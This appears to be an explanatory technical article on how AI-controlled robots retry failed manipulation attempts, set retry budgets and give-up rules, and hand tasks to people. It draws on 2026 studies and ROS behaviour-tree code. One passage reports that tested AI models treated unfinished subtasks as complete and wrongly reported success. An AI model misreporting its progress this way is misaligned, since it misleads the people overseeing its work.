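*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recorded why each attempt failed and what happened on the next one. It tested general-purpose AI models that control a simulated robot one gripper movement at a time, without a VLA. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) attempted 22 tasks, each from five starting layouts. All four used VIA, an interface with a 3D view of the scene where the model can position a virtual gripper before it moves the robot. Fable and Astra were also tested with a plainer interface that supplies colour and depth images.

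Each task consists of subtasks. For example, setting up a laboratory machine means placing a plate, closing the lid, securing the latch and turning a knob. A model could retry a subtask as often as the budget for the whole task allowed, and it was instructed to explain what had gone wrong before trying again. These conditions are better for retrying than those of a VLA without memory.

With VIA, Astra completed 34% of subtasks within one try, 43% within two and 50% within five or more. These percentages are cumulative and are out of all subtasks, including those the model never reached because it ran out of budget or got stuck earlier, so they don't show how often a retry succeeds. Depending on the model and interface, 18% to 38% of subtasks had no attempt.

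Suppose Astra reached 80% of its subtasks. Its first try then failed on 46% of all subtasks, and its second try completed 9% of all subtasks, or about 20% of those first-try failures. Including the subtasks it never reached would lower that rate to 14%. The retries Astra actually made probably succeeded more than 20% of the time, because it never retried some of its failures. Sharma and colleagues also followed each retry to its outcome, and averaging those results across the causes of failure gives a success rate of roughly 27% for Astra. If Astra reached 80% of its subtasks, its first tries succeeded on about 43% of those, so a retry was less likely to succeed than a first try but still had a reasonable chance.

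The researchers sorted failures into three groups. In a precision miss, the model chose the right approach but carried it out inaccurately. For example, a beam might land within 25 mm of its target when the task allowed a sideways error of only 0.6 mm. In a wrong approach, the model chose an unsuitable grasp or movement. In the third group, it misread the scene and worked on the wrong object. The table shows the results with VIA as percentages of the retries after each kind of failure.

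| Model | Success after a precision miss | Another precision miss | Success after a wrong approach | Another wrong approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 66 | 2 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 67 | 15 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37 | 46 | 26 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 50 | 22 | 48 |

Sol repeated a wrong approach on 76% of its retries and recovered on 2%. Even if those retries were independent, Sol would have only an 18% chance of recovering within ten. Fable recovered on 26% of its retries, which under the same assumption would give it a 45% chance within two. Whether a given cause of failure justifies another attempt can therefore depend on the model.

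Of the failures here, precision misses are the closest to independent, but about half of Astra's retries after a precision miss ended in another one. Better visual feedback may help, since Astra's success rate after a precision miss was 26% with the plainer interface and Fable's was 27%. No model succeeded on its next try after working on the wrong object. Each model had only 5 to 14 such retries, too few for a reliable rate, but more tries also did little to correct misreadings of the scene overall.

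A failed retry can still be progress. When Astra retried after a wrong approach, 25% of the retries ended in a precision miss, meaning the approach was now right but not accurate enough. A supervisor that records both attempts only as "failed" would miss this improvement.

The models also treated some unfinished subtasks as complete, which ended the retries even where another might have worked. This happened on 24% of attempted subtasks for Astra with VIA and on 39% for Opus. For each combination of model and interface, the model ended only one to six of the 110 trials by reporting that it could not do the task.

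### Changing the position or the grasp

*Learning from Physical Experience* (2026) gives the model that controls its robot a sensible written rule: use the evidence from a failed attempt to change the next one, and do not repeat an unchanged action after the same rejection. The model can, for example, change the arm's position, the viewpoint, the direction of approach or the grasp point.

The simplest way to make another attempt more likely to succeed is to change the arm's position, which can work even if the policy stays the same. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) tested three VLAs on ten long simulated tasks. Doubling the time limit raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, so most failures were not due to a lack of time. The paper then added a small program that estimates the probability of failure from signals inside the VLA. When the estimate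 is high, a controller moves the arm back along its recent path and returns control to the same policy. Under the same doubled time limit, this cut failures by 19%, 30% and 48% for the three VLAs.

The controller retraces the arm's actual motion rather than the motion the policy commanded. If an obstacle had blocked 10 cm of commanded motion, reversing the commands would send the arm 10 cm too far back. The gripper also reopens if the arm retreats past the point where it grasped an object. As in *SafeLoop*, going back does not restore the scene, and the retreating arm can push displaced objects further.

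Backing up can also spoil runs that were going well. If S is the share of runs that would succeed and F the share that would fail, recovering a fraction c of the failures and ruining a fraction b of the successes changes the success rate by

cF − bS

Retries help most where the policy often fails. For pi-0.5 on one set of easy tasks, successes outnumbered failures by 124 to 1, so ruining 1% of the successful runs would lose more successes than rescuing every failed run would gain.

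*Harness VLA* (2026) uses a planner to move the arm back to a position from which the VLA tends to succeed, then calls the VLA again. But a new starting position doesn't help if the same error is built into every grasp. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), an AI model wrote a program for stacking cubes and added a retry after failed grasps. The retry ran in about 20% of episodes but didn't improve success, because it used the same sideways correction as the first attempt and so tended to miss in the same way.

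The model then varied the correction on each retry. Grasping improved, but the program also used the correction to decide where to put the cube down, so the placement target shifted by 1.5 cm and caused new failures. After the model separated the two settings, the success rate reached 83%. When varying a retry, it helps to check what else the change affects.

A robot can also use experience to choose how to vary its attempts. The method in *From Knowing to Doing Precisely* (2026) looks up grasps that succeeded in visually similar scenes and moves the next grasp towards their weighted average. It then adds random variation, partly in the directions in which those grasps differed. This should waste fewer attempts than random changes alone, as long as the stored scenes really resemble the present one.

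Pressing harder is another possible change, and it worked on the chalky blackboard, but it doesn't fix a tilted gear.

### Changing the plan

In *VLCP*, GPT-5.5 writes a short program to control a simulated arm, then rewrites it every 50 steps after receiving new images and measurements. A 500-step episode allows about ten versions. Across 57 tasks, the system succeeded in 35.1% of episodes, compared with 3.5% when it wrote the program only once.

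A grasp failed in 55 episodes. The model recovered in 15 of them, after a median of three rewrites of its code. In one of these 15, it noted in the code that the gripper had closed before the hand was low enough, and the next version moved the hand lower. In the 40 episodes without a recovery, the model kept approaching the object but never lifted it.

The resulting recovery rate of 27.3% is not the chance that one retry succeeds, because an episode could contain several. If each of the 55 episodes allowed five retries and all failures were independent, a 6% chance per retry would produce the same figure. So would a mixture in which about a quarter of the episodes were easy to rescue and the rest could not be rescued. These two cases require very different limits on retries, and a recovery rate per episode can't distinguish them. *VLCP* counts an episode as recovered once the robot lifts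 the object, even if it later fails to place it. The simulator also supplies the objects' positions, whereas a real robot would have to estimate them and could repeat the same error each time.

A plan can also improve between episodes. Astra failed all five of its initial trials on a gamepad assembly task. Sharma and colleagues had it review those failures and write advice for itself, and with that advice it completed three of five new trials. It then revised the advice and completed all five. Ten trials with advice are a small sample, but retrying without it is unlikely to have produced this improvement.

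On five other tasks, giving Astra a record of one successful episode raised its average score from 53.5% to 73.0%. Trials that ran out of time or steps fell from 19 to 6 out of 50, which is consistent with Astra having been stuck on wrong approaches. Better plans evidently don't fix inaccurate movements or poor checking, since the two tasks that required precise placement did not clearly improve, and Astra wrongly reported success in 12 trials with the example and 12 without it.

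### Changing the instruction

A policy may have every skill a task requires and still stall between two steps. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such stalls in simulated kitchens with two policies, a VLA and a model that predicts future video along with its actions. On single-step tasks, the policies succeeded 86.2% and 79.2% of the time. On longer tasks, they often stopped making progress, defined as 320 steps without a change in any subgoal.

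Researchers collected 500 stalled states, restored each one in the simulator and let the same policy continue from it six times with different random choices. With the original instruction, 97% of these continuations made no further progress within another 320 steps. Random variation can rescue a misplaced grasp, but it rarely helped here. The states all came from episodes that ended in failure, so the figure excludes stalls that cleared up by themselves and probably overstates how persistent stalls are in general.

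The researchers then replaced the instruction for the whole task with the correct next step, such as turning on a particular burner. The share of continuations that completed the next subgoal rose 4.6-fold, or by 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to 13%. Roughly 87% still did not complete it in the time allowed, although Tao and colleagues describe the instruction as resolving the stall.

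A new instruction helped when it named the correct next step. Paraphrasing the original task had no clear effect (a gain of 1.3 points, within the range of chance), and naming the wrong step made success less likely than leaving the instruction alone. A VLM that used only camera images to choose from a list of possible next steps achieved 91% of the gain from always naming the correct step.

Rewording an instruction can even break a policy that works. *VLCP* changed "pick up the butter and place it in the basket" to "put the butter in the basket", and the success rate of its comparison VLA fell from 96% to 0% on that task. Across six tasks, rewording lowered the rate from 97.3% to 75.0%. The drop to zero is too large to dismiss, even though each reworded task had only ten episodes.

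The timing of help also matters. When the VLM coach supplied instructions throughout every episode, it rescued 28.7% of the episodes that the policy failed alone. But overall success fell from 47.4% to 41.9%, because the coach also caused failures in episodes that the policy would have completed alone. A supervisor should therefore wait for evidence of a stall before changing the instruction.

*Body and Soul* (2026) describes a system in which a VLM first responds to a stalled robot by narrowing the instruction to the current step, shortening it, or identifying the object by its colour, shape or location. After two verified physical failures at the same step, such as two missed grasps, the VLM can take over for a limited time. The failure count carries over when the instruction changes, because otherwise the system could keep resetting it by rephrasing the same request.

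### Changing the policy

If a policy keeps making the same mistake, the robot can update the policy before trying again. In Hao and colleagues' method, a second model estimates how promising each state is and identifies the actions followed by the largest drops in that estimate. The method then samples alternative actions from the policy, selects the most promising ones that differ moderately from the failed action, and trains the policy to prefer them. This takes ten training steps and a matter of seconds. The next attempt also includes small random changes to the motion.

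This method reached 63.4% on the six tasks where plain retries reached 59.1%. The gain is modest, and the result is still far below the 95% that would have been possible if failures were independent.

Training between episodes can have a larger effect. Tao and colleagues kept the successful episodes in which the VLM had coached the robot, relabelled them with the original instruction and trained the policy on them. The policy then succeeded in 59.3% of episodes without a coach, up from 47.4%. Training it on the same amount of data from its unaided successes raised the rate only to 51.9%, presumably because those episodes contained little it could not already do.

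*FoRe* trains a separate policy just for retrying grasps. It addresses robots that carry on with an empty gripper after a miss, a failure that *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) also reports. Such a robot never makes a second attempt, so extra time doesn't help. The method works as follows:

1. Force readings divide each demonstration into a grasping part and a transport part. The developers train one policy on each.
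2. A third policy, for retries, starts as a copy of the grasping policy. To imitate the moment after a miss, the developers put the simulated arm in a pose from early in the transport part but leave the object where it was.
3. From each such starting point, the retry policy makes several attempts. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the force reading remains steady during a test lift, and 0 if it doesn't.
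4. Training makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely.
5. During a task, the controller calls the retry policy when the gripper should be holding something but the force has dropped to almost nothing. When contact returns, the transport policy resumes.

The score for attempt i in step 4 is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

where Rᵢ is its reward and R̄ the average reward of the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The method can therefore make an occasional success more frequent, but it has nothing to learn from a starting point where every attempt fails.

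In simulated tests with a suction gripper, the system succeeded in 76.2% of episodes without retries, 82.4% when it retried with the ordinary grasping policy, and 87.6% when it used the trained retry policy. Retrying with the ordinary policy thus provided slightly more than half of the total gain. Success fell to 80.1% when the controller relied on force alone, without checking whether the gripper was supposed to be holding anything, because it could treat a deliberate release as a failed grasp.

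On a real arm, the complete system raised average success from 26.7% to 51.7% with one VLA and from 48.3% to 70.0% with pi-0.5. Separate grasping and transport policies also contributed to these gains, so the retries account for only part of them.

The controller can detect a failed grasp only after the gripper has made contact. If the gripper closes on air beside the object, the grasping policy keeps running and the retry policy never starts. Once the retry policy starts, the switching rule keeps it running until contact returns, without counting attempts. If the object has rolled out of reach, the policy could retry endlessly, so the supervisor has to impose a limit.

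### Matching the change to the cause

A supervisor usually has to infer the cause of failure from a few attempts. Misses scattered around the target suggest chance, while misses on the same side suggest a fixed error.

| Likely cause | Evidence on retrying | Change most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error in a movement | Plain retries raised door-opening success from 46.7% to 80.7% | Return to a good starting position and try again |
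| Precision miss | 33% of Astra's next tries succeeded, and 9% of Sol's | A small correction based on the measured error |
| The same grasping error each time | Repeating the same correction did not improve cube stacking | A different grasp point or correction |
| Arm in an unfamiliar position | Doubling the time limit added 2.3 to 3.7 points, while backing up cut failures by 19% to 48% | Retrace the arm's path, then retry |
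| Wrong approach | 22% of Astra's next tries succeeded, and 2% of Sol's | A new plan, ideally based on a successful example |
| Wrong object | No next try succeeded, but there were few cases | An instruction that identifies the object, or a person's help |
| Stall between steps | 97% of continuations made no progress | The correct next step, which raised subgoal completion from about 3% to 13% |
| Empty gripper after a failed grasp | A plain second grasp raised success from 76.2% to 82.4% | A trained retry policy, which reached 87.6% |
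| Hidden obstacle or impossible task | No unchanged attempt can succeed | Remove the obstacle or stop |

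## Setting a retry budget and a rule for giving up

If a hidden lid is blocking the food box, the robot should stop, but a supervisor rarely has direct evidence of the lid. After a few failures, the supervisor has to either allow another attempt or end the task. Developers can set a retry budget, which limits in advance the attempts, time or other resources the robot may use on a step. They can also program a give-up rule, a condition that ends the task whether or not the budget is used up. A good give-up rule is more complex than a budget, which can be a single number in a settings file, because the rule has to weigh the chance of success against what another attempt could use up or damage.

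### What the budget counts

The simplest budget is a maximum number of attempts. When Hao and colleagues trained policies on their own retries, they allowed five attempts per episode on three of the six simulated tasks and three attempts on the rest. But attempts vary in length. On the low-cost arm in *Practice Is Not Free*, a successful attempt in the first session took 18 to 40 seconds, and a failed one could take 48. At those speeds, five attempts can take from a minute and a half to four minutes.

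A time limit allows only a few slow attempts, but a fast robot can press on a jammed part many times in a minute. The budget therefore also needs limits on other running totals, such as joint travel, force, heat and the number of displaced objects.

In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), an AI agent controls the robot by running scripts, under written rules that allow at most 300 counted commands and 45 minutes. The rules also require the agent to change strategy if an approach keeps failing, and state that the scene cannot be reset. A grasp may take only a few commands, so 300 could allow dozens of attempts at the same object. A written limit also needs a program that enforces it, because a model can miscount.

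Some budgets limit planning rather than movement. In *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026), a large pretrained model writes the robot's plans, and the system may call it at most 11 times per trial. Repeated motions, releases and attempts to secure a grasp happen within a single step of the plan and don't count toward this limit. If each plan contained one grasp that the robot could try three times, 11 plans would allow 33 grasp attempts. The limit is a sensible way to control computation, but it doesn't protect the object from repeated handling.

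### Where one attempt ends

A VLA moves continuously and usually doesn't mark where one attempt ends and the next begins, so a program can count attempts only by counting some event.

One way to count attempts is to detect contact. *FoRe* treats a grasp attempt as under way when the force reading exceeds a threshold while the gripper is switched on. A counter based on this condition would stay at zero if the gripper kept closing on the air beside a cup.

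The policy itself can also learn to mark the end of a subtask. *CycleVLA* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds two numbers to the usual seven in each robot action. One estimates progress through the current subtask, in tenths, and the other signals that the subtask is over. Both are noisy, so the program acts on a signal only if it repeats, either immediately or after a gap of at least two steps. The approach depends on the policy's own estimate, which may be least reliable when the robot is stuck.

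A time limit can end any attempt, even one that produces no contact or progress signals. In the pilot session of *Practice Is Not Free*, the arm twice in a row hovered one or two centimetres above a cube instead of picking it up. The program still counted two failures because it ended every attempt after 800 control steps, or about 48 seconds. When an attempt does produce contact or progress signals, a supervisor can use them to recognise its end earlier.

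### Where the counter sits

Many robots run on behaviour trees, which are programs arranged as a tree of nodes. Each node reports success, failure or "running" to the node above it, which uses this to select what runs next. BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used library for building these trees, has a node that retries a failed action. In an example from the Robot Operating System (ROS) project, this node tries to open a door up to three times (`num_attempts="3"`).

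The official description in ROS's *retry_node.h* reads: "Use -1 to create an infinite loop." With that setting, the node repeats the action until it succeeds or another part of the program interrupts it. This is convenient for harmless actions such as waiting for a network connection, but a reviewer should treat -1 as a missing limit on any step where the robot touches something.

A positive number doesn't guarantee a limit either. The code in ROS's *retry_node.cpp* shows several ways in which a robot can exceed it:

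- The count rises only when the action reports failure. A learned policy that never reports failure keeps the node in the "running" state, and the count stays at zero.
- The count returns to zero when another part of the tree halts the node. Suppose the limit is three, but a planner halts the node and revises the plan after every second failure. The count then goes 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0 and never reaches three.
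- The count also returns to zero after the last permitted failure. If a higher node runs the same branch again, the robot gets another three attempts.
- The node reads its limit again after each failure, in case the action inside it has changed the setting. An action can therefore raise its own limit.

These are reasonable choices for a general library, where an interrupted action is often unrelated to the next one. They become a problem when a developer uses the node as a safety limit.

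When one retry limit is nested inside another, the possible number of attempts multiplies. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* describes the default behavior tree of a navigation package for mobile robots. The tree's outer node allows six retries, or seven rounds, and the path-following node inside it allows one retry per round, so the robot can try to follow a path up to 14 times. Between rounds, it clears its obstacle maps, turns on the spot, waits five seconds or backs up 30 cm. Repeated attempts may be harmless for a robot on an open floor, but a manipulator with the same nested limits could press on a glass 14 times.

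Software differs in what a retry limit counts. A limit of 3 allows three attempts in BehaviorTree.CPP's retry node, which counts the first attempt, but four in Nav2's *RecoveryNode*, which counts only the retries. A reviewer can check how many attempts the robot makes by giving it an impossible task and counting how often it touches the object.

The retry count is safest in a record outside both the policy and the planner, tied to the physical object and the step. A new plan, a reworded instruction or a restarted program then doesn't reset the count. The record should not rely on the planner's labels, because "grasp the cup" and "pick up the mug" may describe the same attempt.

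### A cap that moves the robot on

*CycleVLA* shows that a robot can keep working after it reaches a retry cap. When the policy estimates that it is 90% of the way through a subtask, GPT-5.2 receives images from two cameras and predicts whether the subtask will succeed. If GPT-5.2 predicts a failure, it chooses an earlier subtask to return to. The robot gets there by reversing its recorded motions. It then samples eight possible action sequences from the policy and carries out one that closely resembles several of the others.

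The robot can retry each subtask up to three times. After that, it finishes the subtask and goes on to the next one even if GPT-5.2 still predicts a failure, which Ma and colleagues call "forcing completion". The episode ends only with success, the end of the subtask list or a separate time limit. Moving on makes sense if the prediction may be wrong, but if the robot has failed to grasp a cup, it may go on to pour from a cup it isn't holding.

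Each retry counts against the subtask the robot returns to, so a failure discovered later can't reset the count. But returning to an early subtask means repeating everything after it. The third subtask can therefore run up to ten times if the time limit allows, once at first and then after up to three returns to each of the first three subtasks. Reading "three retries" as "at most four grasps" would underestimate the wear on the object.

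The complete system raised the success rate from 89.3% to 95.3% on a set of simulated tasks. Ma and colleagues did not compare different caps, so the result doesn't show whether a cap of three is a good choice. The system also assumes that reversing the arm's motion restores the earlier state, but that would not undo a spilled drink. It has not yet run on a real robot.

In one test, they ended each episode as soon as GPT-5.2 predicted a failure. If every prediction had been correct, success would have stayed at 89.3%, because the episodes cut short would have failed anyway. It fell to 79.7%, so roughly one episode in ten ended on a false alarm when the robot would probably have succeeded. Episodes averaged 110 seconds, about half the full system's 215.

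### When another attempt is worth its cost

If a task is certainly possible and every attempt has the same known chance of success p, the number of past failures is irrelevant to whether the robot should try again. If the first attempt was worth making, so is the twentieth. The robot should therefore continue until it succeeds or, if p is too low to justify an attempt, not start at all.

Failures matter because, as in the earlier example of hopeless tasks, each one makes it more likely that the task is impossible. If q is the probability, before the first attempt, that the task is possible, Bayes' rule gives the probability after n failures:

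qₙ = q(1 − p)ⁿ / [q(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − q]

The next attempt succeeds with probability p·qₙ. Let V be the value of success, c the cost of an attempt and H the net value of a hand-over, meaning what a person's help is worth after subtracting the trouble of providing it. If the robot stops now, the result is worth H. If it makes one more attempt and then stops, the expected value is

p·qₙ·V + (1 − p·qₙ)·H − c

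This is greater than H when

p·qₙ·(V − H) > c

The robot should continue while this holds and stop when it doesn't.

For example, take q = 0.9 and p = 0.6. Success saves someone ten minutes of work, which counts as V = 1. Each attempt uses the equivalent of a minute and a half, so c = 0.15. Nobody is available to help, so H = 0.

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is possible | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
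|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 54% |
| 1 | 78% | 47% |
| 2 | 59% | 35% |
| 3 | 37% | 22% |
| 4 | 19% | 11% |

After three failures, another attempt has an expected value of 0.22, which is more than the penalty of 0.15 for trying again. After four, the expected value is 0.11, so the robot should stop.

Suppose each attempt also has a 5% chance of damage that would take 20 minutes to fix, which counts as 2 on the same scale. This raises c by 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, to 0.25, so the robot should stop after three failures.

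Finally, suppose someone can finish the job with five minutes of effort, so that H = 0.5. A successful attempt gains only 0.5 over handing the task to that person. The first attempt has an expected gain of 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 needed to justify an attempt. After one failure, the expected gain of another attempt is about 0.235, which is below 0.25, so the robot should hand the task over.

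The same policy on the same task should therefore stop after one, three or four failures, depending on the damage it may do and who is nearby. A developer who reuses a retry limit from another project also adopts that project's assumptions about possible damage and who is nearby.

The next table shows the average net value of different limits in these three cases.

| Limit on attempts | No damage, no helper | Risk of damage, no helper | Risk of damage, helper available |
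|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Developers don't need precise estimates to choose a reasonable retry limit, because a limit one above or below the best one works almost as well. A limit of ten is clearly worse, and with no limit, a robot could retry an impossible task indefinitely.

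The effect of p is less obvious. With no damage and no helper, a robot with p = 0.9 should stop after two failures, because it would rarely fail twice on a possible task. With p = 0.3, it should stop after seven, because each failure is weaker evidence that the task is impossible. With p = 0.15, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

A developer can estimate p and q from a log of similar tasks. Suppose the robot retried after every first failure, and 540 of 1,000 tasks succeeded on the first attempt and 216 on the second. Under the formula's assumptions, the second count is the first multiplied by 1 − p. So 1 − p = 216/540 = 0.4, which gives p = 0.6 and q = 0.54/0.6 = 0.9. A third attempt should complete about 86 more tasks (216 × 0.4). If the log shows 20 or 150, the chance of success isn't constant and the formula needs adjusting.

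Such adjustments are likely because the chance of success depends on why the last attempt failed, as Sharma and colleagues found, and because a checker that mistakes successes for failures distorts the log. If an unchanged retry tends to repeat the miss, as in *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, q must be the chance that this particular approach can work, which may be much lower than the chance that the task is possible.

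H can also stand for resetting the workspace and starting again, instead of a person finishing the job. *TCAM for Autonomous Deformable Manipulation* (2026) describes a winning entry in a time-limited robot competition. When a failed grasp, a badly misplaced item or a difficult wrinkle made recovery unlikely in the remaining time, the team stopped the robot and reset the workspace, because a fresh start had better odds than another retry. People made that decision by watching the robot, since the system could not make it automatically.

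### When looking one attempt ahead is enough

The give-up rule compares stopping now with making exactly one more attempt. Considering only one attempt is enough in this model because each failure lowers qₙ while the cost of an attempt stays the same. If the next attempt isn't worth its cost, no later one will be either.

Mathematicians call a stopping problem "monotone" if, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it keeps favouring it whatever happens next. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, credits the idea to Chow and Robbins (1961) and proves that the one-step rule is optimal for these problems when the number of stages is limited. The rule is also optimal without that limit if the possible reward is bounded and the accumulated penalty can only grow, as is the case here.

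The chapter includes a proofreading problem that closely resembles the robot's. Each reading of a text costs c₁ and each misprint left in it costs c₂. The proofreader should keep reading while the number of misprints that the next reading is expected to catch exceeds c₁/c₂. In one version, that expected number shrinks by the same proportion after every reading, so the best number of readings is known in advance. Likewise, if each of the robot's failures is equally informative, the give-up rule is a fixed limit on attempts that a developer can calculate before the robot starts.

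The one-step rule still works if attempts become more expensive, for instance because the motors heat up, or if a failed attempt can push the object out of reach. Both make later attempts less attractive. The rule can stop too early if a later attempt could be better than the next one, as in these two cases:

- **Recovery takes two steps.** Suppose the robot can remove the lid and then push the box in, each at a cost of 0.15, and the push then has an 80% chance of success. Removing the lid achieves nothing by itself, so the one-step rule rejects it. The two steps together have an expected net value of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.
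- **The robot can find out more.** After four failures in the example without damage or a helper, the chance that the task is possible is 19%, and the rule ends the task. Suppose that moving a camera would cost 0.05 and show for certain whether something is in the way. If nothing is, the robot can continue until it succeeds, at an average cost of 0.25, for a net value of 0.75. Looking is then worth 0.19 × 0.75 − 0.05, or about 0.09, which is better than stopping.

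As the chapter explains, if an optimal rule exists, continuing is right whenever the one-step comparison favours it, so the comparison can err only by stopping too soon. A program therefore needs to consider longer plans only when the comparison favours stopping. It can then check whether a different approach or a better view is worth the effort, and stop if neither is.

### A retry limit tested on a real arm

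*Practice Is Not Free*, by Vedant Telrandhe and Sushil Sharma, is a rare attempt to measure the effect of a retry limit on a physical robot. They built an SO-101 arm from printed parts and trained two policies for it. One places a cube in a tray and the other puts it back on the table, so the robot can practise without someone resetting the scene every time.

A camera program determines whether each attempt succeeded. Another program keeps what the researchers call a cost ledger, which records each attempt's duration, total joint travel and any human help. Joint travel is a stand-in for wear, and the researchers haven't yet compared it with motor current or temperature.

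In the ten-minute pilot session, six of 11 attempts succeeded. Failed attempts took up 242 of the 434 seconds (56%) in which a policy was controlling the arm. The session ended with the hovering arm. The program followed a feasibility rule, which selects whichever task the cube's position allows and calls a person only if the cube is in neither the tray nor the marked area on the table. Because the cube was still in the tray, the rule selected the same task again, and would have kept doing so at 48 seconds per attempt.

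The researchers then compared the feasibility rule with one that also called a person after two consecutive failures. They ran three sessions with the first rule and two with the second.

| | Feasibility rule | Limit of two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Total robot time | 30.9 minutes | 20.1 minutes |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (79%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Share of execution time lost to failures | 27% | 36% |
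| Robot time per success | 50 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Joint travel per success | 7,690 degrees | 8,326 degrees |
| Human interventions per success | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 seconds | 10.4 seconds |

The limit looks worse on every measure, but the difference across five sessions is not statistically significant. A gap in success rates at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five (p = 0.21), and the evidence for a difference in lost time is weaker still (p = 0.40). With three sessions against two, the session-level comparison could not have produced a one-sided p-value below 0.1, however different the rules were. The researchers also repaired the wrist after the first two sessions, and five of the six interventions under the limit came from one session.

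The limit probably explains little of the gap in success rates. Both rules used the same policies, and the limit stopped the robot only three times in 32 attempts. Three pauses seem too few to lower the success rate by 13 points.

The ledger records 10.4 seconds of human time per success under the limit. Of that, 7.1 seconds went to cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach, which needed a person under either rule. A single 130-second repair accounts for most of those 7.1 seconds. Session setup took 2.5 seconds per success, and the unnecessary calls triggered by the limit took only 0.8.

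Failures did not cluster. After a failed placement, the next placement succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), about the same as the overall rate of 28 out of 47 (60%). If that holds in general, this robot was close to the case where the task is certainly possible and past failures don't predict the next result, so a limit could only interrupt useful retries. At a 60% success rate, 16% of ordinary placements would begin with two failures and trigger a call. However, the 95% interval for 8 out of 13 is roughly 36% to 82%, so moderate clustering could easily have gone unnoticed.

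The conditions also produced few repeated failures for the limit to stop. After the pilot, the researchers retrained the policy that had hovered over the cube, using 25 extra demonstrations that started from failure states. It then succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts. None of the sessions under the feasibility rule had more than two failures in a row. The comparison shows that a limit of two is too strict for a policy with a 60% success rate on a feasible task, but it provides little evidence about a robot facing a locked drawer.

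The researchers also designed a rule that takes costs into account. It compares the chance of success straight after a failure with the chance from a fresh start, and calls a person only if

(p_fresh − p_now) × 50 seconds > λ × 8.8 seconds

One success is worth 50 seconds of robot time, a requested reset took 8.8 seconds, and λ is the weight of a second of human time relative to a second of robot time. At λ = 1, a reset would have to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points to justify requesting it.

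The researchers replayed the five sessions and applied this rule at the ten decision points, using only data from earlier attempts. At every point, a fresh start appeared slightly less likely to succeed than continuing. The rule therefore never called for help at any λ from 0.05 to 4, and would have avoided both unnecessary stops. A program that never called for help after a failure would have done the same. The rule hasn't yet controlled the arm, and the replay contained no hopeless state that required stopping.

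### Why keep a fixed limit

*Practice Is Not Free* supports the common objection that fixed limits are crude. A limit of two treats a robot that narrowly missed the same as one that has no chance. Using a single limit for every step is worse, because a limit of six attempts would abandon only 0.4% of possible tasks if each attempt has a 60% chance of success (0.4⁶), but 26% if each has a 20% chance (0.8⁶).

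However, a fixed limit guarantees that the robot will stop retrying, which an estimate cannot do. If the robot may make six attempts of at most 20 seconds each, it spends no more than two minutes trying, even if the success checker, p and q are all wrong. *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* uses a fixed retry budget to ensure that the robot either finishes or turns to its user after a finite number of attempts.

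A rule that relies on an estimated chance of success has no such bound. Suppose a learned model predicts that chance from the current image alone. If the scene looks the same after every failure, the model may output 40% every time. With a penalty of 0.15 per attempt, the rule would let the robot retry forever. A planner can cause the same problem by treating every small variation as a new approach with a fresh chance of success.

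The instructions in *Learning from Physical Experience* show how hard it can be for a written rule to end a task. The model may give up only if observation shows that the task can't be completed safely, or if several materially different attempts have failed in the same way and no safe, feasible strategy remains untried. Uncertainty and "elapsed effort" are not sufficient reasons. This guards against giving up after one missed grasp, but it doesn't account for the resources each attempt uses. A capable model can nearly always propose another untried strategy, so on a hard task the attempts may end only when the model reaches the limit on its calls.

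The two kinds of rule work best together, with the estimate allowed to stop the robot early but never to extend the fixed limit. Before each attempt, the supervisor makes these checks:

1. Has the robot reached its limit on attempts or time for this step, counting attempts under earlier plans?
2. Would another attempt be likely to exceed an allowance for force, heat or displaced objects?
3. Is p·qₙ·(V − H) still greater than c?
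4. If not, is there a different approach or a better view that would be worth its cost?

The robot stops trying if the answer to either of the first two questions is yes. It also stops if the answer to the third is no, unless the answer to the fourth identifies something worth trying. Any further attempt still counts towards the limits.

The fixed limit should be high enough that it rarely stops the robot from finishing a task it could complete. For a step with a 60% chance of success per attempt, a limit of six attempts would be enough, if the damage limits allow that many. In all three cases of the worked example, the give-up rule would stop the robot after at most four failures. If the robot often reaches six attempts, the estimates are probably wrong, and the developer should correct them before raising the limit.

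## Handing the task to a person

A robot that stops after its last permitted attempt may still have an object in its gripper or an arm wedged inside a fridge. A person then has to take over the task, or at least decide what to do about it. The hand-over needs a trigger, a safe way for the robot to wait, a useful message and a set of choices for the person. It also needs a rule for returning control, or the robot may resume the same failed attempts.

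### A decision table for one grasp

*A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* adds hand-over rules to an existing grasping policy without retraining it. After each grasp, a program called Watchdog uses the gripper's motor effort and finger position to assign one of six labels, each with a default response.

| Label | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| SUCCESS | The gripper seems to have a stable hold | Finish, or ask the user if a camera check suggests it is the wrong object |
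| EMPTY | Nothing is in the gripper | Retry once, then ask the user |
| SLIP | The robot had the object and lost it | Stop safely |
| WEAK | The hold is marginal | Stop safely |
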